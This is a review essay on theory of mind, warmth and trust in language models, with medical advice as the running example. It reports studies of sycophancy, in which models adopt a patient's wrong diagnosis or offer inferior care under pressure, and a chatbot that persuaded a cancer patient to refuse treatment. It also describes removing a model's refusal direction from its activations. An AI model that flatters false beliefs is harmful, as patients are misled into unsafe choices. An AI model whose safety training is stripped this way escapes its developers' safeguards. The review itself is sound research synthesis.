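# Theory of mind and warmth in language models, and their effect on user trust where stakes are high

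## Theory of mind, warmth, trust and reliance

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce text of their own. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people now ask about illness, money and personal trouble. Researchers have studied how well the models track what people know, believe and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They have also studied warmth, the impression that an agent is friendly and means well. Either might lead a user to trust a chatbot, even one that gives bad advice.

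Suppose a patient with flu asks a language model which antibiotic will get them back to work by Monday. The question rests on a false belief, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. *Antibiotic Resistance* (Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina, 2025) reports that two in five French adults surveyed in 2024 did not know that antibiotics are useless against flu. *Use of antibiotics in Europe down, but more needs to be done* (EUbusiness, 2022) summarises an earlier survey across Europe, in which half of respondents thought antibiotics kill viruses.

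A study needs to measure separately whether the model works out what the patient believes but never quite stated, whether its reply sounds kind, and whether the patient follows the advice. A curt reply can identify the patient's mistake exactly and still fail to persuade them, while a kind one can miss the mistake, name an antibiotic and lead the patient to ask for a prescription.

### Theory of mind and mind attribution

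The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as purposes, beliefs and doubts, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Someone who infers what the flu patient believes can predict that the patient will press a doctor for pills.

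Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task, which requires recognizing that someone believes something untrue. But answering a question about a belief is easier than acting on it. A model could correctly report that a patient thinks antibiotics cure flu, and still give the patient a dosage without correcting the belief. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, define mentalization as inferring other people's beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices, which is close to what others call functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the link between models' representations of beliefs and their planning of actions as brittle.

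A model's replies are also weak evidence of what it has internally represented about a user. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small open models generate messages from users with particular traits, such as friendliness or hostility, and then asked each model for its impression of the sender. When the sender asked the question, the answers on warmth matched the intended trait only about half the time, because the models strongly favoured compliments. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations recovered the trait in 80 to 90% of cases. The experiment shows that a model can give a pleasant reply while its activations encode a less pleasant impression of the user. It tested traits, however, and beliefs may be harder.

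Mind attribution is a user's judgement that a system thinks or feels, whether or not it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that labelling a model a companion changes which capacities people see in it. The label does not improve what the model can infer about the flu patient, so a rise in mind attribution is not evidence of a rise in theory of mind.

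### Warmth, competence and empathy

The usual account of warmth comes from the stereotype content model, a theory of how people judge individuals and groups. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) reviewed the evidence that people make these judgements along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is perceived intent, including friendliness, helpfulness and sincerity, while competence is the perceived ability to carry out that intent. American respondents admired groups they rated high on both, such as the middle class. They pitied elderly people as warm but not competent, envied rich people as competent but cold, and felt contempt for groups they rated low on both.

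People judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. After seeing a face for a tenth of a second, they judge its trustworthiness much as they would with unlimited time, and more consistently than they judge its competence. Fiske and colleagues attribute this to survival, because a stranger's intentions matter before the stranger's skill does.

The warmth and competence model applies at least partly to artificial agents. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) recruited 501 people to play a coin-collecting game with trained software agents. Some agents took only coins of their own colour, while others took every coin they could, which made their partner lose points. The researchers also made some agents clumsy by replacing half their moves. Players rated the considerate agents as much warmer, and ratings of warmth and competence predicted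 which partner players wanted better than the score did. Between two selfish agents, players preferred the clumsy one. The agents did not speak, so their perceived warmth came entirely from actions with visible consequences. A chatbot's warmth comes mostly from wording, which it can produce without giving anything up, and how far the result applies to chatbots is an open question.

Fiske and colleagues list trustworthiness among the warm traits, so a questionnaire that follows their definition closely will show that warmth goes with trust partly because it measures trust twice. Later work, which *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* summarises, splits warmth into sociability (being open, friendly, likeable) and morality (being honest and sincere), and finds that morality has more influence on impressions. The split is useful for chatbots because a reply that cheerfully endorses the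 antibiotic is high on sociability but low on honesty.

Empathy involves both abilities from the flu case. Cognitive empathy means showing that one understands what another person feels or thinks ("you're worried about missing more work"). Affective empathy means showing that one shares the feeling ("I'm so sad to hear that"). Both definitions describe what a reply displays, whether or not the model feels anything. Cognitive empathy looks like evidence of theory of mind, but a stock phrase can give the same impression even if the model has inferred nothing about the person.

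### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence. A warm reply need not be sycophantic, since it can sympathise with the flu patient at length and still refuse to recommend the drug. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, separates the two by instructing its grader to ignore agreeable wording and check only whether the medical answer matches the user's false claim.

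Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, measured how often this happens in diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 medical cases written in the first person, and each model returned a ranked list of five diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding symptoms or other evidence. The models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close rival of the right one. In half of its conversations, Gemma-3-27B accepted a disease that the researchers had invented, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

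Some of this switching is a response to pressure in general. A simulated patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. Not every switch meant losing a correct answer, since most of the cases came from a collection so hard that earlier models often started out wrong.

A model that voices disagreement may also still go along with the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated parents, pet owners and adult children who asked for inferior care on someone else's behalf. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 maintained its clinical objections to acid-suppressing medicine for a baby that spat up, but offered the medicine anyway. When caregivers stated a preference for the worse option, good advice turned bad 10 to 51 percentage points more often, depending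 on the model, than when they asked neutral follow-up questions. The caregiver's manner alone, such as fear or an appeal to authority, added 2 to 7 points.

In both experiments the simulated users stated what they believed or wanted, so the models did not need to infer it. A model with better theory of mind could infer the flu patient's unstated belief and correct it sooner, but it could also flatter that belief more precisely.

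### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Organisational researchers distinguish trust from trustworthiness. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trustworthiness belongs to the other party and has three parts: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (holding to principles the truster accepts). People also differ in how readily they trust others in general.

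In Mayer and colleagues' trust model, benevolence alone is not enough. They describe a well-meaning mentor who does not know whom in the company to tell about what, and who may seriously harm a protégé's career. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a chatbot that explains well how flu spreads has not shown that it can be trusted on drug doses. The model is awkward to apply to software because it covers only parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition. Using it for chatbots therefore assumes that users attribute some degree of mind to them.

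Engineers who study automation make a different distinction, between trust and reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action unless workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own judgement interferes. The flu patient may trust the chatbot but still follow a spouse's advice, or may distrust it but follow it because the clinic is shut.

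Trust, whether defined as an attitude or a willingness, precedes the act of relying on something. For a chatbot, it is a user's willingness to depend on the system at some risk. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, but people's answers may differ from their behavior. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers about each other with how easily they could persuade one another and how much they would invest. The questionnaire answers had either little relation or a strongly negative one to these behavioral measures. The study had no human participants, so it gives reason for caution about the method but no direct evidence about patients.

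People can rely on a system too much or too little. Overreliance means following wrong advice. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

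### Measuring reliance

For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that a treatment helps 30 patients in 100, a chatbot says 70, and the user settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75, meaning the user moved three quarters of the way to the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. It doesn't measure whether moving was wise. With the same weight of 0.75, the user's error falls from 35 to 5 if the true figure is 65, but rises from 5 to 25 if the true figure is 35.

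Yes-or-no decisions raise the same problem. In an invented example, users face 100 such decisions, and a chatbot's advice is right on 80 of them. A plain version and a warm version of the chatbot give identical advice. Users who reject the advice make the right decision only when the advice is wrong.

| | Plain version | Warm version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users accept right advice | 72 | 76 |
| Users reject right advice | 8 | 4 |
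| Users accept wrong advice | 8 | 18 |
| Users reject wrong advice | 12 | 2 |
| Total acceptances | 80 | 94 |
| Total mistakes | 16 | 22 |

With the warm version, acceptance rises from 80 to 94, which a company tracking only acceptance would count as a success. But mistakes also rise, from 16 to 22. Users would make 20 if they followed every piece of advice, so their own judgement makes the results slightly worse. They accept 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, so they have nearly stopped telling the two apart.

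This result depends on the chatbot's accuracy and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If acceptance rates stay the same but accuracy rises above about 91%, the warm version leads to fewer mistakes, because users have less wrong advice to accept and more right advice to reject. If rejecting good advice does more than two and a half times as much harm as accepting bad advice, the warm version is better even at 80% accuracy. The example also holds accuracy fixed, whereas training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

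### High stakes

Stakes are high when a wrong decision can cause serious or irreversible harm that the user cannot easily check for in advance. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025, a chatbot wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse, so he refused the treatment. Checking the chatbot's claims took outside experts. His son obtained opinions from two doctors who had written a study the chatbot had cited, and both contradicted it. Riley still held out until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

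### Two routes to trust

A chatbot's reply could plausibly lead a user to trust it in two ways, though both are hypotheses. In the first, the reply shows a grasp of what the user believes, so the user feels understood, credits the system with a mind or with ability, and comes to trust it. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a loop of this kind, in which outputs that resemble theory of mind prompt people to see the system as human-like, which leads them to attribute still more mind to it.

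In the other route, warm wording suggests benevolence, which makes the user feel cared for and more likely to trust the model. The coin game provides some evidence for this. But Fiske and colleagues also report that people discount warm behaviour in others because anyone can be nice when it suits them, and a user who assumes that a company programmed the kindness has an obvious reason to discount it further.

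Separating the two routes requires experiments that change one and hold the other constant. This is hard because a sentence like "you must be worried about missing work" shows both understanding and concern. Experiments may also be too short. Mayer and colleagues propose that perceived benevolence matters more as a relationship develops. If so, a ten-minute experiment would understate the effect of warmth on someone who has talked to the same chatbot for a year.

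## Written tests of whether models track beliefs

If users trust a chatbot because it seems to understand what they believe, it matters whether it actually does. Most of the evidence comes from short written stories followed by a question about what a character thinks, a format psychologists developed for children.

### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, tested children aged three to nine with stories like this one. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

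To answer "the cupboard", a child has to remember that Maxi put the chocolate there, notice that he was out when it was moved to the drawer, conclude that he still thinks it is in the cupboard, and predict from that belief where he will look. Children often manage this at four or five. A child who answers "the drawer" has reported where the chocolate is. The test works only if Maxi's belief is false, because if he had watched the move, a child who reported the chocolate's real location would also be right.

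Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used two dolls, Sally and Anne, for their version in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns to look for it. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis in the comparison group, 23 said Sally would look in the basket. In another variant, a child finds sweets in a crayon box, then says what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find.

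### Forty new stories for language models

A language model can take the same test in writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023; final version 2024) tested 11 models on 40 new tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks so that models could not recall them from training. Half the stories were about mislabelled containers and half were about objects that someone moved.

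In one story, Sam finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but full of popcorn, and reads the label without looking inside. The model then had to continue a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what the bag is full of. Kosinski also wrote three control versions in which Sam's belief should be true. These controls catch models that follow a simple rule, as shown by this comparison of the correct word with the output of two such rules.

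| Version of the story | Correct word | Rule: repeat the label | Rule: name the contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label says "chocolate", Sam does not look inside | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn |
| Sam looks inside before reading the label | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |
| Label says "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn |
| A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |

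Each version was also run with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and with a second sentence that tested whether the model knew what was really in the bag. This made 16 completions per task, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. Two slightly older OpenAI models solved 20%, and the oldest solved none.

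The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the differences. If a model gets each of a task's 16 completions right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a fraction p¹⁶ of the tasks. A score of 75% corresponds to getting about 98% of completions right, and a score of 20% to about 90%. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in particular stories. The strict rule is still reasonable for a system that gives advice, since each patient needs the system to be right about them.

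### Small changes to the stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on small variations of two stories it had passed in an early draft of Kosinski's study, with four variations per story. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what she believed was inside. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

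The failures were not entirely consistent. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favored "popcorn" by 58% to 36% when completing a sentence about what Sam was delighted to find. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but then traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. This sensitivity to an extra space suggests that the model does not track Sam's beliefs very closely.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine got 100 easy multiplications right, such as 3 × 7, but failed completely on 213 × 261, nobody would conclude that it had learned to multiply with over 99% success, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. This seems to be a sound argument against GPT-3.5 having a general procedure for tracking beliefs, but it applies to later models only if they fail in the same way.

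GPT-4 did pass tests similar to some of these changes. Kosinski added the control stories after critics and reviewers objected. GPT-4 continued with "popcorn" 99.6% of the time in the version where a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, and 88.5% of the time in the version where Sam opened the bag first.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container stories a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. On this account, the models could represent Sam's belief but misjudged what she could see. A chatbot that makes this mistake about a patient would still attribute the wrong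 belief to them, though developers might find the mistake easier to fix than an inability to represent beliefs.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave Ullman's variations on these stories to 757 people and to GPT models. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but the people also failed half of the variations. So failing one variation cannot by itself show that a model lacks something every person has.

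### Hints, irony and faux pas

In their main study, Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on five kinds of material, including standard false-belief stories. They ran 15 separate sessions with each model and gave each test to about 50 people. The models and the people all scored near the maximum on the false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people at understanding hints, irony and a set of stories about situations such as lies and misunderstandings.

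GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa visits a friend who has just put up new curtains, calls them horrible and says she hopes the friend will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. She evidently didn't, but the GPT models usually replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether she more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it.

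LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one session, although it was the weakest model on most of the other tests. The correct answer to the key faux pas question is always "no", and follow-up tests suggested that the model tended to say that characters did not know things, whatever the story. Its high score may therefore reflect this bias.

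Keller and Eisenmann report that some critics think GPT-4's results are inflated because the published tests were probably in its training data. Strachan and colleagues had anticipated this by writing new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on those. That rules out memorised wording as the explanation, though a model could still have learned the general plot of such stories.

Performance also varied a good deal between tests. On *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a broad collection of social stories written from scratch, GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs but about 11 percentage points worse overall. Yet *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order inferences (what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on through six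 levels), though people rarely need such inferences to advise someone with an illness like flu.

### Whether word patterns are enough

These scores leave room for doubt about whether the models track beliefs, because models train on text that includes many retellings of the Sally and Anne story. A model could learn from these that when someone leaves the room and an object moves, the answer is the first container. It would then pass the test without connecting the answer to what Sally saw.

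One of Ullman's variations fits this suspicion well. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and later they both come back. Mark should know where the cat is because he moved it, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking it was in the basket. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about Kosinski's study. Researchers who test animals have spent decades designing experiments to exclude simpler explanations, and Pang and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same, including a check for learning by association.

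Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far word patterns can support reasoning about false beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that much of the earlier research relied on OpenAI's GPT models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Trott and colleagues instead used 41 models whose weights anyone can download. They reused 192 passages from an earlier study, made up of 16 versions each of 12 stories in which one character moves another's belongings. The owner is present for the move in half of the passages and away in the rest.

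For each passage they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations as the next word:

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

The log odds should be positive if the owner missed the move and negative if the owner saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the owner was there. The best model had the correct sign on 74.5% of passages, and the average across models was 56.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and people who read the same passages were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

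Trott and colleagues then tried to predict each person's answer from a model's log odds. For every model, adding whether the owner had seen the move improved the prediction. People were therefore responding to something about the owner's knowledge that the log odds did not fully capture.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after the wording "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". English speakers often say "thinks" when the belief is doubtful, and a model can learn this from text alone. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. The original location is the correct answer in every false-belief story, so researchers who use "thinks" in a test question push models towards the correct answer.

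These results only partly support the sceptic. A third of the models responded to who had seen what, and a rule about word order could not explain this because the materials balanced which location came first and which came last. The sample also leaves out the commercial chatbots that most people use. Most of the 41 models were small, and Llama 3 70B, the best of several larger models in a supplementary test, scored 73.4%.

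The objection can also be overstated. Everything a language model does comes from patterns in its training data, so finding that its answers depend on such patterns proves little about whether it tracks beliefs. That depends on the procedure the model learned. Keller and Eisenmann similarly argue that a model trained on a simple objective, predicting the next word, does not necessarily learn something equally simple. A procedure that records who saw what and uses the record to answer would count as tracking, even though the model learned it from text.

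### Right answers with wrong beliefs behind them

A model's answer to a single question about a story is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box. But when it has to list every character's beliefs, it misstates what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

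OmniToM tests models in two stages, using 895 stories from *ToMBench* with 22,343 statements of fact and belief. In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists what each character believes. In the second, it receives the correct list and labels each belief in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to hold it and who else has access to the information.

Bawatneh and colleagues scored the first stage with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's statements that match the answer key) with recall R (the share of the key that the model found):

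F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored highest, with 61.6 out of 100. It answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy at labelling, at 86%. Models were weakest at labelling who had access to what, with scores from 56% to 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67% on this, compared with 95% for saying how many levels of belief a statement involved.

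Skill at listing beliefs was only loosely related to skill at answering questions. Gemma-3 27B, another Google model, came second at listing beliefs but ninth on the ordinary questions, with 54%. Other models answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about something that happened while that character was absent.

The F1 scores are not a reliable measure of the share of beliefs that models track. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answer key, and it had scored only 72.9 against lists that people made. GPT-5 judged which statements matched, and when Llama-3.3 70B judged instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking barely changed. The finding that models struggle to track who knows what is more reliable, because it appears at both stages and labelling did not need a judge.

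That weakness affects the step where Maxi's absence matters, and it would also affect advice. If a woman asks a chatbot how to raise a diagnosis with her brother, a useful reply depends on whether he has heard about it from the doctor, from their mother, or not at all. These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, but the chatbots of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Stating a belief and applying it

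A model can also correctly infer what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with a set of stories called SimpleToM. In one story, the crisps in a closed can have gone mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. Leading models almost always answered correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but when asked what she would do next, they often predicted that she would report it.

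GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, predicted the character's behaviour correctly in 49.5% of cases, no better than guessing between the two options. The score rose to 93.5% when the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4o evidently had the information but did not use it unless prompted. Models that reason at length before answering may partly prompt themselves in this way, so the original gap is a poor guide to current systems.

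Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. They wrote that most benchmarks test only whether a model can predict what someone will do, which they call literal theory of mind. They distinguish this from functional theory of mind, which guides a model's own choices. Their evidence came from repeated games, where models could predict a partner's next move and still respond poorly to it.

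This is a fair criticism of every test described so far. Even SimpleToM only requires a model to say what Mary will do, not decide what to tell her. But the tests still have value, so "broken" is too strong if it means worthless. A model that cannot say what Mary knows is unlikely to advise her well, so a low score is informative even where a high one is not.

### Beliefs that users state about themselves

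In all these stories, a narrator tells the model what is true, for example that the bag contains popcorn or that the chocolate is in the drawer. The false belief belongs to a character who takes no part in the conversation. Someone who asks for advice is both the narrator and the character. The flu patient only asks for an antibiotic, so the model has to notice the false belief behind the request and supply the truth from its own knowledge.

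Suzgun and colleagues came closer to this situation in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In some questions, a user says "I believe that" before a statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes even if the statement is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the statement was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

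The newer models in the study correctly confirmed that a third person held a false belief in 95% of cases, but did so in only 62.6% of cases when the believer was the user. A high score on stories about Sally and Sam therefore does not show how well a model handles the beliefs of the person it is talking to.

A plausible explanation is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes. A model trained this way treats "do I believe that antibiotics cure flu?" as a question about antibiotics and answers no. This probably does little harm in a single exchange, since the patient still hears the right fact, but it would matter more in a longer conversation. A patient who believes antibiotics cure flu may already be taking some left over from last winter. A doctor who notices the belief will ask about that, while a model that responds only to the factual error may correct it without asking.

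Sycophancy involves the opposite mistake of treating the user's belief as fact. To advise a patient well, a model must keep belief and fact separate, so that it can acknowledge what the patient believes, say that it is wrong, and address anything the patient has done because of it.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models poorly understood that knowing something, unlike believing it, requires it to be true. A user who writes "I know this rash is an allergy" has expressed confidence, and the model still has to judge whether the claim is true. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now well behind the leading models, so these failure rates may not apply to current models. They do show that a model can do well in one test format and poorly in another that looks easier.

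### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can answer the shortcut objection more directly by looking at what a model computes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied three models with downloadable weights, chiefly Llama-3-70B, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. After each story, the model is asked what one character believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have seen what went into it.

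Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives each character, object and drink an internal tag for its position in the story, first or second. It stores the tags for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their tags to the stored ones and retrieves the position of the right drink. It then uses that position to retrieve the word "coffee". They call this pattern a lookback, because the model retrieves information from where it first appeared when a question requires it.

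The evidence comes from experiments that alter the model's internal state. The researchers ran the model on the story above, where the answer is "coffee", and on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the model's internal activity from one point in the second run into the first. If that activity already contained the second story's answer, the model should say "tea". When they copied activity from the middle layers, the model said "beer" instead.

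The lookback account predicts "beer", even though it is the wrong answer to both stories. At that stage the model carries only the information that the answer is the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer. When the researchers copied activity from later layers, after the model had retrieved the word, it output "tea" in all 80 cases. Loose associations between words would not explain this behavior.

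Another mechanism tracks who can see whom. When the story states that one character can observe the other, the model forms a tag for that statement and uses it to add the other character's actions to what the observer knows. Replacing the internal activity for "cannot observe" with that for "can observe" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink.

This is good evidence that large models can follow a systematic procedure for keeping apart what two people know. However, the researchers analysed only stories that the model already answered correctly, so they did not show what happens when it fails. The stories also have two characters and a fixed structure, although a supplementary test found signs of the same mechanism in another set of stories. The most important limit is that the text states explicitly who can see whom. Models did badly at working this out in OmniToM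 and in Pi and colleagues' transparent-container stories.

The mechanism may also have little to do with minds. Matching a person and an object to a state would work equally well for remembering who ordered which dish. The mechanism may still be relevant to theory of mind, since people presumably use ordinary memory to keep track of others' beliefs too. But the experiment shows only that the model accurately tracks who knows what, not whether it has any more general concept of belief.

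In a 2025 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Wu and colleagues identified parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, to which its theory-of-mind scores were especially sensitive. Disturbing as few as one in 100,000 of a model's parameters noticeably lowered those scores. It also impaired the model's general understanding of language and its ability to locate information in a text. The sensitive parameters were closely tied to how models encode the position of words. These results fit well with the position tags that Prakash and colleagues found, but they are poor evidence for a separate component devoted to other minds.

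Some readers may suspect that a model's ability to track beliefs goes along with its claims about its own mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this on three small models. Safety training discourages chatbots from claiming to be conscious. The researchers located the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing unsafe requests, and removed it:

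x′ = x − r(r · x)

Here x is the model's activity at some point and r is a unit vector along the refusal direction, so x′ has no component in that direction. The altered models rated their own consciousness about two points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests, including SimpleToM, did not change significantly. Scores on one test fell by about four points, which narrowly missed significance, so a small effect is possible.

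The result is weak evidence on whether models really track beliefs, but it helps distinguish that ability from what chatbots say about their own minds. A chatbot may follow a user's beliefs well even if it insists it has no mind, or badly even if it talks about its feelings. Users' impressions of a chatbot's mind are separate from both.

The evidence that models really track beliefs is therefore strongest for short stories that make clear who saw what. In these stories, at least some models use a procedure that works out beliefs from the relevant information, rather than only repeating familiar word patterns. The evidence is much weaker for conversations with patients, who rarely explain what they have read, what their doctor told them or which parts they misunderstood. A model has to infer all of that before it can make use of a record of who knows what.

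## Games and dialogues in which a model must act on another's beliefs

A question about a story usually makes clear that somebody's belief matters and whose belief it is, and it often lists the possible answers. A chatbot advising the flu patient gets none of this help, so it has to notice that a belief matters, find out what the belief is (perhaps by asking), and choose a reply that suits that belief. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all three only about half the time.

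A model that has to act can also rely less on remembered answers, because its partner's moves keep creating new situations. However, winning a game doesn't prove that a player tracks beliefs. A player can win at rock-paper-scissors by noticing that the opponent plays rock too often, without considering what the opponent thinks. The most informative experiments therefore test separately whether the model infers its partner's beliefs correctly and whether it chooses well given those beliefs.

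### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduced a word game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. In the game, two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win if they pick the same word.

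In one round, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and the right choice depends on what each player knows.

| What the players know | Right word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | Surgery is the only profession that both players know about |
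| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It does not depend on knowing either profession |

The prompts also tell each player what the other knows. When knowledge is unequal, the tailor may be drawn to "fabric", but the surgeon has no reason to choose it. The tailor may also be tempted by "stitches", but the surgeon can't see that it links the two professions. The surgeon knows that the partner has been told about the surgery, and so can pick "scalpel" and expect the partner to do the same.

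Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models through 1,260 games, varying the professions (ten pairs), what the players knew (three states) and the prompt (three versions). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, chose correctly in nearly 100% of games, both when the two players knew everything and when their knowledge was unequal. Most of the other models chose correctly in roughly 20–30% of games with unequal knowledge. The models did better than two players choosing at random, who would both pick the right word in about 6% of games, but two copies of one model may also match because they have the same tendencies.

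When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if prompted to think about what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

When knowledge was unequal, most mistakes came from the better-informed player, who chose its own word or the shared one. The most common errors in the models' written reasoning were misstating or ignoring what the partner knew, often by treating private knowledge as shared. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although the prompt stated the opposite, and chose "fabric". A doctor makes a similar mistake by telling a patient "it's viral" and assuming the patient will conclude that antibiotics won't help.

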